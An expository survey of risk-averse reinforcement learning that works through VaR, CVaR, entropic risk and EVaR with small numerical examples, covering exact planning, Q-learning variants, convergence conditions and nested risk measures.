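# Risk-averse reinforcement learning: from exact planning in small known problems to learning in large unknown ones

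## Risk measures, decision processes and the gap between planning and learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error how to make a sequence of decisions. The agent receives a numerical reward after each decision, and the standard aim is to collect as much reward as possible on average. Risk-averse reinforcement learning instead puts extra weight on bad outcomes and accepts a lower average reward in exchange.

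*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) motivates risk aversion with a medical case. An aggressive treatment may work best for most patients but badly harm a few, so a doctor may reasonably choose a milder one that works slightly less well for the majority. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) lists autonomous driving, the timing of liver transplants, HIV treatment and the sale of investments among the applications. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) traces the idea from Howard and Matheson's 1972 work on expected utility to the risk measures that researchers later borrowed from finance.

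Exact methods for computing risk-averse behaviour exist, mostly for problems that are small and fully known. For agents that maximise an average, the step from solving such problems to learning is well understood, but it depends on a property of averages that most risk measures lack.

### Decision processes and the Bellman equation

The usual model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s,a,s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy uses only the current state and perhaps the time, while a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened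 so far. The return is the total reward of one episode, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. It is random because the transitions are random.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses a three-state example small enough to solve by hand. From the start state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and action 2 swaps the two probabilities. Leaving the good state gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and both the good and bad states lead back to the start. Here, p = 0.8 and γ = 0.9.

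The Bellman equation defines the value V(s) of a state, the best average return available from it, through the values of the states that can follow:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)], with the sum over next states s′.

Here it gives V(good) = 1 + 0.9 V(start) and V(bad) = 0.9 V(start). If action 1 is best, V(start) = 0.9 [0.8 V(good) + 0.2 V(bad)]. Solving these equations gives V(start) ≈ 3.79, V(good) ≈ 4.41 and V(bad) ≈ 3.41. Taking action 2 once from the start and then returning to action 1 would yield 3.25, which is less than 3.79, so action 1 is best.

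A computer can solve larger problems using the same equation. Value iteration, the simplest form of dynamic programming, starts from any guess for V and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps are enough to bring the error below 1% of its initial value. Grand-Clément also proves that when the goal is to maximize the expected return, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, without randomness or memory of the past.

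### From planning to learning

All of this is planning, where the transition probabilities and rewards are known and the agent's policy can be computed from them. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish planning from reinforcement learning proper, where the model is unknown and the agent must find its policy from sample runs. The agent can estimate the model first and plan with the estimate, or it can learn without a model, which is called model-free learning.

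Q-learning is the classic model-free method. It keeps a table of numbers Q(s,a), each an estimate of the average return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When the agent takes action a in s, receives reward r and lands in s′, it adjusts one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)],

where η is a step size. In the three-state example, start with zeros and η = 0.5. The agent leaves the good state, collects 1, and the entry for that move rises to 0.5. Later action 1 carries it from the start to the good state; the reward is 0, the target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the entry for action 1 rises to 0.225. Value spreads backwards one observed step at a time, and no transition probability appears anywhere.

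The method works because each target is a random draw whose average would be the value the Bellman equation requires if the table were already correct. Taking small steps towards many draws averages out their randomness. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives three conditions for the table to converge to the true values with probability 1. Rewards must be bounded, every state-action pair must be visited infinitely often, and step sizes must shrink slowly enough for their sum to be infinite but fast enough for the sum of their squares to be finite.

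A table is feasible only when there are few states. Function approximation replaces the table with a function with adjustable parameters, now usually a neural network. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns from stored past transitions to predict the Q-learning target. A slowly changing copy of the network computes the targets to keep training stable. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average return.

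### One gamble, several measures of risk

A risk measure turns a distribution of returns into one number, and here a higher number is better. For example, suppose the choice is between a sure payment of 10 and a gamble that pays 20 with probability 0.9 and loses 30 with probability 0.1. The sure payment has a value of 10 under every measure below.

| Measure | Definition for a random return X | Score of the gamble |
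|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[X] | 15 |
| Value-at-Risk (VaR), α = 0.1 | The largest z with P(X < z) ≤ α | 20 |
| Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR), α = 0.1 | The average over the worst fraction α of outcomes | −30 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | As above | −5 |
| Entropic risk measure (ERM), β = 0.1 | −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)] | about −7.6 |
| Entropic Value-at-Risk (EVaR), α = 0.2 | The highest value, over β > 0, of ERM plus log(α)/β | about −23.2 |

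The gamble has the higher mean, to which the possible loss contributes only −3. Its advantage is even larger under VaR, the return that the agent reaches or beats with probability at least 1 − α. At α = 0.1, VaR ignores the loss, which has a probability of exactly 10%, so VaR would still be 20 if the loss were −3,000. With the original loss of −30, lowering α to 0.09 reduces VaR to −30. At exactly 0.1, VaR depends on a convention, since any number between −30 and 20 qualifies as a 10% quantile. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2024) uses the upper end, as the table does, while *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) uses the lower.

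VaR can also rate a diversified position as worse than a concentrated one. Doubling the stake on one gamble gives a VaR of 40 at level 0.1. Splitting the same money over two independent copies of the gamble gives totals of 40, −10 and −60 with probabilities 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and VaR drops to −10. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) calls this defect a failure of sub-additivity. VaR is still used in practice. Hau and colleagues note that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, kept it for one class of credit adjustments because it is easier to check against past data.

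CVaR depends on how bad the tail outcomes are. At α = 0.1 it equals the worst case, −30, and would stay there even if the win were 2,000 instead of 20. At α = 0.2 it is −5, because the worst fifth of outcomes is half losses and half wins. For any α of at least 0.1 the gamble's CVaR is 20 − 5/α, so an agent that maximises CVaR takes the sure 10 whenever α is below one half. CVaR is often defined as the average of all outcomes at or below VaR. That is correct for continuous distributions, but for this gamble at α = 0.2 it gives 15 instead of −5.

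Algorithms also rely on two other ways of writing CVaR. The first is the maximum, over all numbers z, of z − E[max(z − X, 0)]/α. At α = 0.2 the best z is 20, and the formula gives 20 − 5/0.2 = −5. The second is the lowest mean that an adversary can produce if it may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. At α = 0.2 the adversary can raise the chance of losing from 0.1 to 0.5, and the mean is again −5.

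ERM uses every outcome, with a weight that grows exponentially as outcomes get worse. It approaches the mean as β approaches 0 and the worst case as β grows. For this gamble, the agent switches to the sure 10 at a β of about 0.03. The drawback is that β has units, so a designer who rescales the rewards has to rescale β too to keep the same choices. An agent with β = 0.1 refuses the original gamble, but if all the stakes are divided by ten, giving a choice between 2 or −3 and a sure 1, it scores the gamble at about 1.4 and takes it. Whether that is a defect depends on the application, since people do treat small bets differently from large ones.

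EVaR removes that problem by taking a level α instead and searching over β. It limits the adversary to a Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average log-ratio between the altered and original probabilities, of at most log(1/α). CVaR's adversary, who can multiply no probability by more than 1/α, always stays within that limit, so EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same α. Here EVaR is −23.2 and CVaR is −5.

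CVaR and EVaR are both coherent. In Grand-Clément's definition for rewards, a risk measure is coherent if a return at least as high as another in every outcome never scores lower, adding a sure amount to a return adds that amount to its score, multiplying a return by a positive constant multiplies its score by the same constant, and a weighted average of two returns never scores below the same weighted average of their scores. VaR fails the last condition, and ERM fails the scaling condition.

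Conventions vary between papers, which makes results easy to misread. For example, *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making* (Delage, 2025) uses costs and a 95% level, which corresponds to rewards and α = 0.05.

### Risk over several steps

Suppose the agent plays the gamble twice in a row. The mean return is 30, or 15 for each play, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. By the tower property, the mean future reward from the current state is the average, over possible next states, of the mean future reward from each. These two facts let the Bellman equation break a problem about whole episodes into many single-step problems.

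Under CVaR at 0.1, each play on its own scores −30, but the two-play total scores −15 rather than the sum, −60. Two losses in a row have a probability of only 0.01, so the worst tenth of episodes consists mainly of episodes with a single loss. A win on the second play may belong to that tail if the first play was a loss, but never if it was a win, so no fixed treatment of the second step on its own can be right.

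ERM is the exception. Its two-play score is about −15.1, exactly twice its one-play score, because the exponential of a sum is a product. Marthe and colleagues proved that, with a finite horizon and no discounting, dynamic programming can exactly optimise only this exponential family and its limiting case, the plain mean, even if it tracks the entire distribution of returns. Their theorem concerns dynamic programming over the original states, so it doesn't rule out optimising other measures by adding information to the state. Discounting complicates even the entropic case. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) derives an exact recursion, but β must be multiplied by γ at every step.

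There are thus two ways to define a risk-averse goal for a sequence of decisions. The first is to apply a static risk measure once, to the return of the whole episode. An agent that maximises static CVaR at 0.1 maximises the average return over its worst tenth of episodes.

A nested risk measure is computed backwards by applying a risk measure to the last reward, adding the result to the reward before it, applying the measure to that sum, and repeating until the first step. This gives a Bellman equation by construction, but the risk aversion compounds with each step.

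Delage describes the choice as one between interpretation and consistency. Static measures are easy to explain, but an agent that reapplies the same measure halfway through an episode may no longer want to follow its original plan. Nested measures avoid that conflict but are hard to interpret. Grand-Clément points out the oddity that a nested score can depend on when rewards arrive as well as on how the total return is distributed. For the two plays, nested CVaR at 0.1 is −60 if the results come one after the other and −15 if both come at once. Under fairly general assumptions, only the entropic measure, including its limits of the mean and the worst case, avoids this dependence on timing and keeps the step-by-step structure.

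### Four obstacles

Unknown transitions, large state spaces, history dependence and uncertain rewards all make it hard to turn a risk-averse planning method into a learning method. These four problems are separate, and solving one can make another worse.

When transitions are unknown, the learner sees one next state at a time. A planner that computes CVaR at some state can list all the next states with their probabilities and pick out the worst tenth, but a learner cannot tell from a single sample whether it belongs to that tenth. Q-learning avoids the equivalent problem for the mean because the mean minimises the average squared error over samples. Statisticians call a statistic elicitable when it minimises an average loss in this way, and Delage uses this property to turn Bellman equations into Q-learning updates. Quantiles have a suitable loss, though for the gamble at α = 0.1 that loss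 is flat between −30 and 20, so samples cannot determine which end of that range to report. The only coherent measures that are elicitable are expectiles, which come from an asymmetric squared error, so CVaR is not elicitable.

Unknown transitions also add epistemic uncertainty to the aleatoric kind. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment and remains even when the agent knows that the gamble loses one time in ten. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's ignorance of that figure, and as Rigter explains, more data reduces it. Risk-averse agents are particularly exposed to it because the outcomes they care about are rare. After 20 plays, about one learner in eight will have seen no losses and will mistake the gamble for a guaranteed 20. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) is among the works that apply risk measures to epistemic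 uncertainty. Robust methods are stricter because they plan for the worst candidate model, without assigning probabilities to the models.

Storing a table of values for every state and action is impractical when the state space is large. A machine with ten sensors, each with ten possible readings, has ten billion states, most of which it will never visit. Function approximation lets a learner generalise from the states it has seen, but the convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes a table, and a neural network's errors may well be largest in the rare, bad situations that determine a tail risk measure.

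The best policy for static VaR or CVaR may depend on what has already happened, a difficulty that does not arise when maximizing the average. For example, an agent that is 20 ahead can absorb a loss that would push an agent already 30 behind into the tail. According to Hau and colleagues' 2024 paper, earlier model-free methods for CVaR all assumed that some Markov policy was optimal. That assumption holds for the mean and for entropic risk but not in general for CVaR or VaR. The standard solution is state augmentation, which adds a variable such as the reward so far to the state. This variable is generally continuous, so a problem with three states becomes one with infinitely many.

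A planner who knows every transition probability can still choose badly if the rewards are uncertain. Suppose the −30 in the gamble is a guess, and the true figure may be anywhere from −10 to −100. At −10 the gamble's mean is 17, and at −100 it is 8, which is less than the sure payment. This uncertainty is epistemic, but practice runs may not reduce it. If the designer inferred the reward function from a few human demonstrations and nobody can measure the true reward during training, the agent can learn the environment perfectly and still not know what an outcome is worth. One response is to apply the risk measure across the candidate reward functions and choose the policy with the highest average return under the least favourable tenth of them.

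## Entropic risk: from exact planning to Q-learning

Risk-averse planning in Markov decision processes began with the entropic risk measure (ERM). Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, looked for the policy with the highest certain equivalent, which is the sure amount a decision maker would accept in place of a random return. They assumed that adding the same sum to every prize in a lottery raises its certain equivalent by that sum. Under expected utility, only linear and exponential utility functions have this property. The certain equivalent is the mean for the linear function and ERM for the risk-averse exponential one.

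Howard and Matheson used value iteration to compute optimal policies for processes of fixed length. For processes that never end, they used policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

### Why entropic risk splits over time steps

Suppose the agent collects a known reward r and then a random return X. Since exp(−β(r + X)) = exp(−βr) · exp(−βX), the known reward can be moved outside the risk measure, so ERM_β[r + X] = r + ERM_β[X].

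The random part splits too. Let S′ be the next state, and let ERM_β[X | S′] be the score of X once the agent knows S′. The exponential undoes the logarithm in the definition of ERM, so exp(−β · ERM_β[X | S′]) is just E[exp(−βX) | S′]. Averaging over S′ gives E[exp(−βX)], and therefore

ERM_β[X] = ERM_β[ERM_β[X | S′]].

This is the tower property of the mean, with ERM in the mean's place. CVaR, VaR and EVaR all lack it. The Bellman equation then needs only one change:

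v_t(s) = max over a of ERM_β[r(s,a) + v_{t+1}(S′)].

A planner who knows the transition probabilities can work backwards from the last step, and the resulting policy needs no memory of past rewards.

### Discounting shrinks the risk parameter

The equation above has no discount factor. Adding one causes trouble because ERM does not scale with its argument, so γ cannot simply move outside. It can move outside if β changes at the same time:

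ERM_β[γX] = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βγX)] = γ · (−1/(βγ)) log E[exp(−βγX)] = γ · ERM_{βγ}[X].

Hence ERM_β[r + γX] = r + γ · ERM_{βγ}[X]. Each further step multiplies the parameter by γ again, so Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, use the level βγᵗ at step t:

v_t(s) = max over a of ERM_{βγᵗ}[r(s,a) + γ · v_{t+1}(S′)].

The optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state and the time step. For example, an agent with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 might choose at every step between a sure 10 and the gamble from the previous section, which pays 20 with probability 0.9 and loses 30 otherwise. The agent declines the gamble the first twelve times and accepts it from the thirteenth on, when βγᵗ first drops below about 0.03. By then a loss of 30 is discounted to about 8.5, and the ERM of such a small bet is close to its mean.

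Parts of this were already known. Jaquette's *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976) had shown that, over an infinite horizon, the best policies under exponential utility need not be stationary, meaning the same at every step. Bäuerle and Rieder's *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2014) had reduced a wider family of problems, including discounted exponential utility, to an ordinary MDP with extra variables in the state. With the shrinking β, the only extra variable is the current time step.

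An endless problem would still need infinitely many value functions. Hau and colleagues stop after T′ steps and follow the ordinary risk-neutral policy from then on, since βγᵗ is close to zero by that time. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, puts ERM at most βΔ²/8 below the mean, where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest possible returns. At step T′ the risk level has shrunk by γ^T′, and discounting shrinks the effect of the remaining error by another γ^T′. The policy therefore loses at most

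β · γ^(2T′) · Δ²/8.

In the repeated gamble, Δ is 500, and planning 50 steps ahead brings the bound below 0.1. Following an arbitrary policy after T′ would give an error proportional to γ^T′, so it would need a planning horizon at least twice as long.

The same decomposition appeared a year earlier in the preprint *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022), which also covered uncertainty about the model. *RASR* puts a probability distribution over transition models and applies ERM to both the model and the chance events within it. By the tower property, the two layers merge into an ordinary ERM problem with averaged transition probabilities. This simplification assumes that the environment draws a new model independently at every step.

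That assumption affects the measured risk. Suppose the gamble's chance of losing is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. If the chance is drawn again for each play, two plays score −15.1 at β = 0.1, the same as with a known 10%. If it is drawn once for both plays, the score falls to −17.1, because a 15% chance of losing would then apply to both. An agent that doesn't know its fixed environment is in the second situation, so the averaged model understates its risk.

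### Finding the best EVaR policy with a grid

A designer who uses ERM has to pick β, and no general rule converts a statement like "worry about the worst tenth" into a value for it. EVaR, which takes a level α instead, lacks the tower property, but it is already a search over ERM scores, and a planner can swap the order of the two searches:

max over policies of EVaR_α = max over β of h(β), where h(β) = (best ERM_β over policies) + log(α)/β.

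Dynamic programming solves the inner problem for each β, which leaves only a search over β. The function h can have several peaks, so a method that climbs to the nearest one may miss the highest. Hau and colleagues try a grid of β values instead. A competing approach, which adds a risk level to the state, turned out to be wrong for both EVaR and CVaR.

Their grid guarantees a policy whose EVaR is within a chosen δ of the optimum. The grid starts at β = 8δ/Δ², where ERM is already within δ of the mean, so a smaller β can gain at most δ. It ends at β = log(1/α)/δ, beyond which the penalty log(α)/β is smaller than δ in size, so a larger β can also gain at most δ. In between, the points are evenly spaced in 1/β so that the penalty changes by δ between neighbours. Since ERM never rises with β, no value between two neighbours can beat the better of them by more than δ.

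The number of grid points grows with the square of Δ/δ, where δ is the tolerance. For a single play of the gamble at α = 0.2, a tolerance of 5 takes about 20 points and a tolerance of 1 takes about 500.

Hau and colleagues tested the method at α = 0.1 on five small standard problems, estimating each policy's EVaR from 100,000 simulated episodes of 100 steps. One comparison used the same grid but kept β fixed over time.

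| Problem | EVaR, β shrinks | EVaR, β fixed | EVaR, risk-neutral policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | −6.73 | −10.00 | −6.53 |
| Gambler's ruin | 5.34 | 4.17 | 2.29 |
| Inventory 1 | 67.4 | 64.6 | 40.6 |
| Inventory 2 | 189 | 188 | 186 |
| River-swim | 303 | 217 | 300 |

Keeping β fixed makes the agent too cautious about the distant future. In river-swim and machine replacement, a fixed β did worse than ignoring risk altogether. The method's gain over the risk-neutral policy was large in gambler's ruin and the first inventory problem and small or absent elsewhere. In machine replacement the risk-neutral policy did slightly better, which can happen when a method is guaranteed only to come within δ of the optimum. Each run solved between 20 and 50 ERM problems and took one to six seconds.

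EVaR also has to serve as an approximation to the measures people want, usually CVaR or VaR. Hau and colleagues say that it is often close to CVaR, but that they know of no systematic analysis of the error. The error can be large, as it is for the gamble at α = 0.2, and a designer who uses EVaR in place of CVaR then gets a much more cautious agent.

### Total reward without discounting

With γ = 1, β stays constant, so the policy no longer needs to depend on time. Many tasks, such as a game or a robot's errand, have no natural discount anyway because they end.

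Su, Petrik and Grand-Clément (2025), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, studied undiscounted problems that are transient, meaning the agent eventually reaches a final state under every policy. They proved that a single stationary policy is optimal for EVaR, and also for ERM as long as the optimal value is finite. Rewards may be positive or negative. A stationary policy is much simpler than a discounted ERM policy because the agent doesn't need to track the time step or its accumulated reward.

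To compute it, they work with the exponential value w(s) = −E[exp(−β · return from s)]. In the final state w = −1, and exponential value iteration repeats, for every other state,

w(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) · exp(−βR(s,a,s′)) · w(s′).

The ordinary value is then v(s) = −(1/β) log(−w(s)). For a fixed policy, the update is linear in w, and policy iteration and linear programming can also solve the problem.

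Values can be infinite even though every episode ends. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 at every step in a state and then leaves with probability one half. The mean return is −2. Each sweep of exponential value iteration multiplies the old value by 0.5e^β, so the iteration converges only if e^β is less than 2, or β is below about 0.693. The score is −3.1 at β = 0.5 and −8.3 at β = 0.69. From about 0.693 on, it is minus infinity, because each extra step halves the probability of a stay that long but multiplies its exponential weight by at least 2.

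With several states, a given policy's values are finite if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries P(s′|s,a) · exp(−βR(s,a,s′)) is below 1. *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Su, 2025) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the exponential Bellman update to be a contraction, meaning that errors shrink with every sweep. EVaR never diverges, because it is computed by searching over β, and a small enough β keeps the score finite.

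Discounting would have hidden the problem. For the mean, a discount of γ is equivalent to stopping with probability 1 − γ after each step, but for ERM the two differ. An agent that receives a reward of −1 at every step forever, discounted by γ = 0.5, has a return of exactly −2 and no risk. If the rewards are undiscounted and the agent instead stops with probability 0.5 after each step, the mean return is the same, but the ERM is unbounded at β = 0.7. Choosing the total-reward criterion therefore simplifies the policy, but it also assumes that the random stopping time is part of the risk.

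### A loss function for learning from samples

All of these methods need the transition probabilities, but a learner has only observed transitions. Putting these directly into the Bellman equation removes the risk aversion, because the ERM of a single observed outcome is that outcome, whatever β is. A Q-learning agent that computed its targets this way would be doing ordinary Q-learning.

Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, get around this with the fact that ERM is elicitable. ERM_β[X] is the number y that minimises the average of

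(1/β)(exp(−β(X − y)) − 1) + (X − y).

The derivative with respect to y is exp(−β(X − y)) − 1. Setting its average to zero gives exp(βy) · E[exp(−βX)] = 1, so y = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)], which is ERM. The learner can therefore find ERM without taking the logarithm of an unknown average. Each sample gives a noisy gradient, and many small gradient steps lead to the minimum.

The algorithm keeps a table q(s,a,β). When action a in state s yields reward r and next state s′, it computes the surprise z and adjusts one entry for each β:

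z = r + max over a′ of q(s′,a′,β) − q(s,a,β)

q(s,a,β) ← q(s,a,β) + η(1 − exp(−βz)).

Ordinary Q-learning would add ηz to the entry. The risk-averse update raises the entry by at most η, however much better than expected the outcome is, but a worse-than-expected outcome lowers it by an amount that grows exponentially with the shortfall. With β = 0.1 and an entry of 0 for the gamble, a win adds 0.86η and a loss subtracts 19η. The average change is zero when the entry is −7.6, the gamble's ERM. At that value, a win adds 0.94η and a loss subtracts 8.4η, but wins are nine times as likely.

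For EVaR, the agent runs this for every β on the grid at once. Each transition updates all of them, so the grid requires more computation but no extra experience. The agent then picks the β with the highest h and returns its policy.

### Convergence and runaway values

The usual convergence proof for Q-learning uses the discount factor, which makes the Bellman update a contraction. Su and colleagues don't discount, so they rely on three weaker properties of the update. Raising any entry of the Q-table never lowers the result, adding a constant to every entry shifts the result by the same constant, and there is exactly one fixed point. A classical theorem from Bertsekas's work on neuro-dynamic programming then guarantees convergence with probability 1, provided the entries stay bounded.

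The conditions on visits and step sizes are the same as for ordinary Q-learning. The theorem also requires z to stay in a fixed interval from z_min to z_max. Under the same conditions, the EVaR version converges to a policy within δ of the best.

The theorem thus assumes boundedness, and the algorithm checks for it. If z ever leaves the interval, the algorithm sets the value to minus infinity and treats that β as too large. In the paying state at β = 1, for example, each step on which the agent stays lowers the entry by 1.72η, while leaving raises it by at most η. Both are equally likely, so the entry falls without limit. As it falls, the z produced by leaving grows until it exceeds z_max.

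Su and colleagues estimate the interval from a preliminary run with β close to zero, which gives a rough mean and range of returns. An interval that is too narrow can reject a good β after one unlucky sample, and one that is too wide lets a diverging run continue for a long time. They leave open how to tell true divergence from bad luck. The lowest β on the EVaR grid also depends on the range of returns, and they do not know whether any method can bound it in advance without the model.

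The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the shape of the loss suggests that learning can be slow. The loss has curvature β · exp(−βz) at z. With β = 0.1 and surprises between −50 and 50, the curvature at −50 is about 22,000 times the curvature at 50, so a step size small enough to be safe after a very bad outcome is too small to learn much from a good one.

### Tests in two small problems

Su and colleagues tested the EVaR version on cliff walking and gambler's ruin. In cliff walking, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal with a reward of 2. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.91 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.03. Five cliff cells carry penalties between 0.5 and 0.9 and send the agent back to the start.

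At α = 0.2, the gap between the learned EVaR and the exact value from linear programming fell to about zero after roughly 20,000 samples in both problems. Across six random seeds in cliff walking, the standard deviation of the EVaR was 0.015. These results are good evidence that the method works at one risk level on problems with a known answer.

The results for α = 0.6 are harder to accept. Over 48,000 simulated episodes, the policy for α = 0.2 had a mean return of 1.92, and its return was always positive. The policy for α = 0.6, which should give more weight to the average, had a mean of −0.074. EVaR never exceeds the mean, so this policy has an EVaR of at most −0.074 at α = 0.6. The policy for α = 0.2 has a positive EVaR at any level because all its returns were positive, so the other policy cannot be optimal for α = 0.6. Either the run had not converged or the reported figures contain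 a mistake. The paper interprets the comparison as a sign that lower α keeps the agent off the cliff. It also states that its convergence result holds for every α, but shows the convergence only for α = 0.2.

### Borkar's earlier algorithm

Borkar (2002), in *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control*, proposed a version of Q-learning for exponential utility in finite Markov chains and proved that it converges with probability 1. The proof uses an ordinary differential equation that describes the average path of the noisy updates. *A Learning Algorithm for Risk-Sensitive Cost* (2008) replaced the table of values with a linear function of state features and also proved convergence.

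These algorithms optimise a different quantity, the long-run entropic score per step of a process that never stops. *Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control* (Biswas and Borkar, 2023) surveys this line of work. The objective suits a power grid or a communication network but not a task with an end, because dividing by an infinite number of steps makes any single loss, however large, disappear. The 2025 algorithm advances on this work by handling finite tasks, where a single large loss counts in full, and by extending to EVaR.

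The update rule of Su and colleagues also has a precedent. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Mihatsch and Neuneier thought that exponential utility had serious drawbacks for learning, and they transformed the surprise z instead of the return. In 2014, Shen and colleagues applied general nonlinear functions to z. The update of Su and colleagues has the same form, with 1 − exp(−βz) as the function. With this particular function and no discounting, transforming the surprise gives the same answer as transforming the return.

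### From tables to neural networks

Su and colleagues point out that their gradient step would work with any differentiable function in place of the table, but they did not try this, and their proof doesn't cover it. The obvious danger is numerical underflow or overflow. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) examines networks that learn the exponential value E[exp(−β · return)] directly. With β = 1, a return of 200 becomes e^−200, or about 10^−87, which a 32-bit floating-point number rounds to zero, while a return of −200 overflows.

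They showed the effect in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, using two risk-averse and two risk-seeking settings. Value estimates and gradients shrank almost to nothing in the risk-averse runs and exploded in the risk-seeking runs. Only one of the four settings produced an optimal policy. To fix this, they had the network output the logarithm of the exponential value. They also split each gradient into a factor between −1 and 1 and a scale factor, then normalised the scale and clipped what was still too large. With these changes, all four settings succeeded. Because CartPole is deterministic, there was no risk to avoid, and the experiment tested only stability.

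The full method, rsEAC, trains one network to choose actions and two others to estimate values. Granados and Pacheco report that it reliably learns risk-sensitive policies with high returns in risky versions of robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. This extends entropic risk well beyond tables, but the guarantees no longer apply. Clipping limits the largest gradients, which for a risk-averse agent tend to come from the worst outcomes.

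rsEAC also changes the objective. To keep long tasks stable, it adds a discount factor but leaves β the same at every step. The agent therefore maximises a nested version of ERM instead of the ERM of its discounted return. This nested version applies the same risk aversion to the distant future as to the next step.

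## Nested risk: applying the risk measure at every step

Unlike undiscounted ERM, CVaR can't be split over time steps without changing the goal. One way to get a Bellman equation for CVaR is to replace the static goal with the nested one, in which the agent applies CVaR at every step to the value of what follows. The agent then no longer maximises the average return over its worst episodes.

### Markov risk measures

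Ruszczyński (2010), in *Risk-averse dynamic programming for Markov decision processes*, started from a requirement called time consistency. Suppose two streams of rewards pay the same amount now, and at the next step the agent will rate the first stream at least as high as the second, whatever happens in between. A time-consistent measure then rates the first stream at least as high today. Ruszczyński proved that, under mild conditions, every time-consistent measure has the nested form

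R₁ + ρ₁(R₂ + ρ₂(R₃ + …)),

where each ρ is a one-step risk measure. The conditions are that a stream of zeros scores zero, that higher rewards never lower the score, and that a reward already known adds its own amount.

This form still allows memory. The measure ρ₃ could depend on the whole history, so that an agent became more cautious after two losses in a row. As Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2012), in *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, explain, the 2010 construction removes this dependence by restricting what the measure can use. A Markov risk measure scores the next step from the current state, the probabilities of the next states and the values of those states. For rewards, the Bellman equation is

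V_t(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + ρ[V_{t+1}(S′)] },

where S′ is the random next state and ρ can be CVaR or any other coherent measure.

Under this equation, the best action at each step depends only on the current state. This is true at the last step, so the value there also depends only on the state, and the same argument applies to each earlier step. Rewards already collected add the same fixed amount to every action's score, so they don't change which action is best. An agent that is 20 ahead therefore acts exactly like one that is 30 behind in the same state, while an agent maximising static CVaR might not. Ruszczyński also derived value iteration and policy iteration for the discounted version.

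### Ten coin flips

Suppose each of ten fair coin flips pays 0 or 10. Under nested CVaR at α = 0.5, the last flip scores 0, because the worst half of its outcomes is 0. The ninth flip pays 0 or 10 plus that score of 0, so it also scores 0. Repeating this step back to the first flip gives the whole series a score of 0. An agent that maximizes this score would take a sure payment of 1 over the series, which pays 50 on average.

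| Score | 1 flip | 10 flips | 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Static CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0 | 37.7 | 460 |
| Nested CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Static CVaR, α = 0.9 | 4.4 | 47.0 | 490 |
| Nested CVaR, α = 0.9 | 4.4 | 44.4 | 444 |

Good and bad flips partly cancel over an episode, so the gap between the mean and static CVaR grows roughly with the square root of the number of flips. Nested CVaR applies the full single-flip penalty at every flip, so its gap grows in proportion to the number of flips. Only one sequence in 1,024 has a total return of 0, so static CVaR reaches 0 only when α is below about 0.001.

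A milder α at each step reduces the problem, but no single setting works for every episode length. If a designer tunes α so that nested CVaR matches a static target over 10 flips, the agent will be much more cautious over 100 flips.

### Consistent plans and shifted models

Nested risk avoids plans that an agent would later abandon. Suppose a first coin flip pays 0 or 100, and the agent then chooses between a sure 4 and a second flip that pays 0 or 10. At the start, static CVaR at 0.5 is the average return over the worst half of episodes, which are those where the first flip pays 0. The best plan after a loss is therefore to take the second flip, which is worth 5 on average. But an agent that has just lost and applies CVaR at 0.5 afresh values the second flip at 0 and takes the 4. With nested CVaR, the agent applies the measure at every step, so it plans to take the 4 from the start and keeps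 to that plan.

*Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures* (Yu and Shen, 2023) cites a portfolio problem with the same pattern, in which a static measure leads a risk-averse investor to act as if indifferent to risk at intermediate stages.

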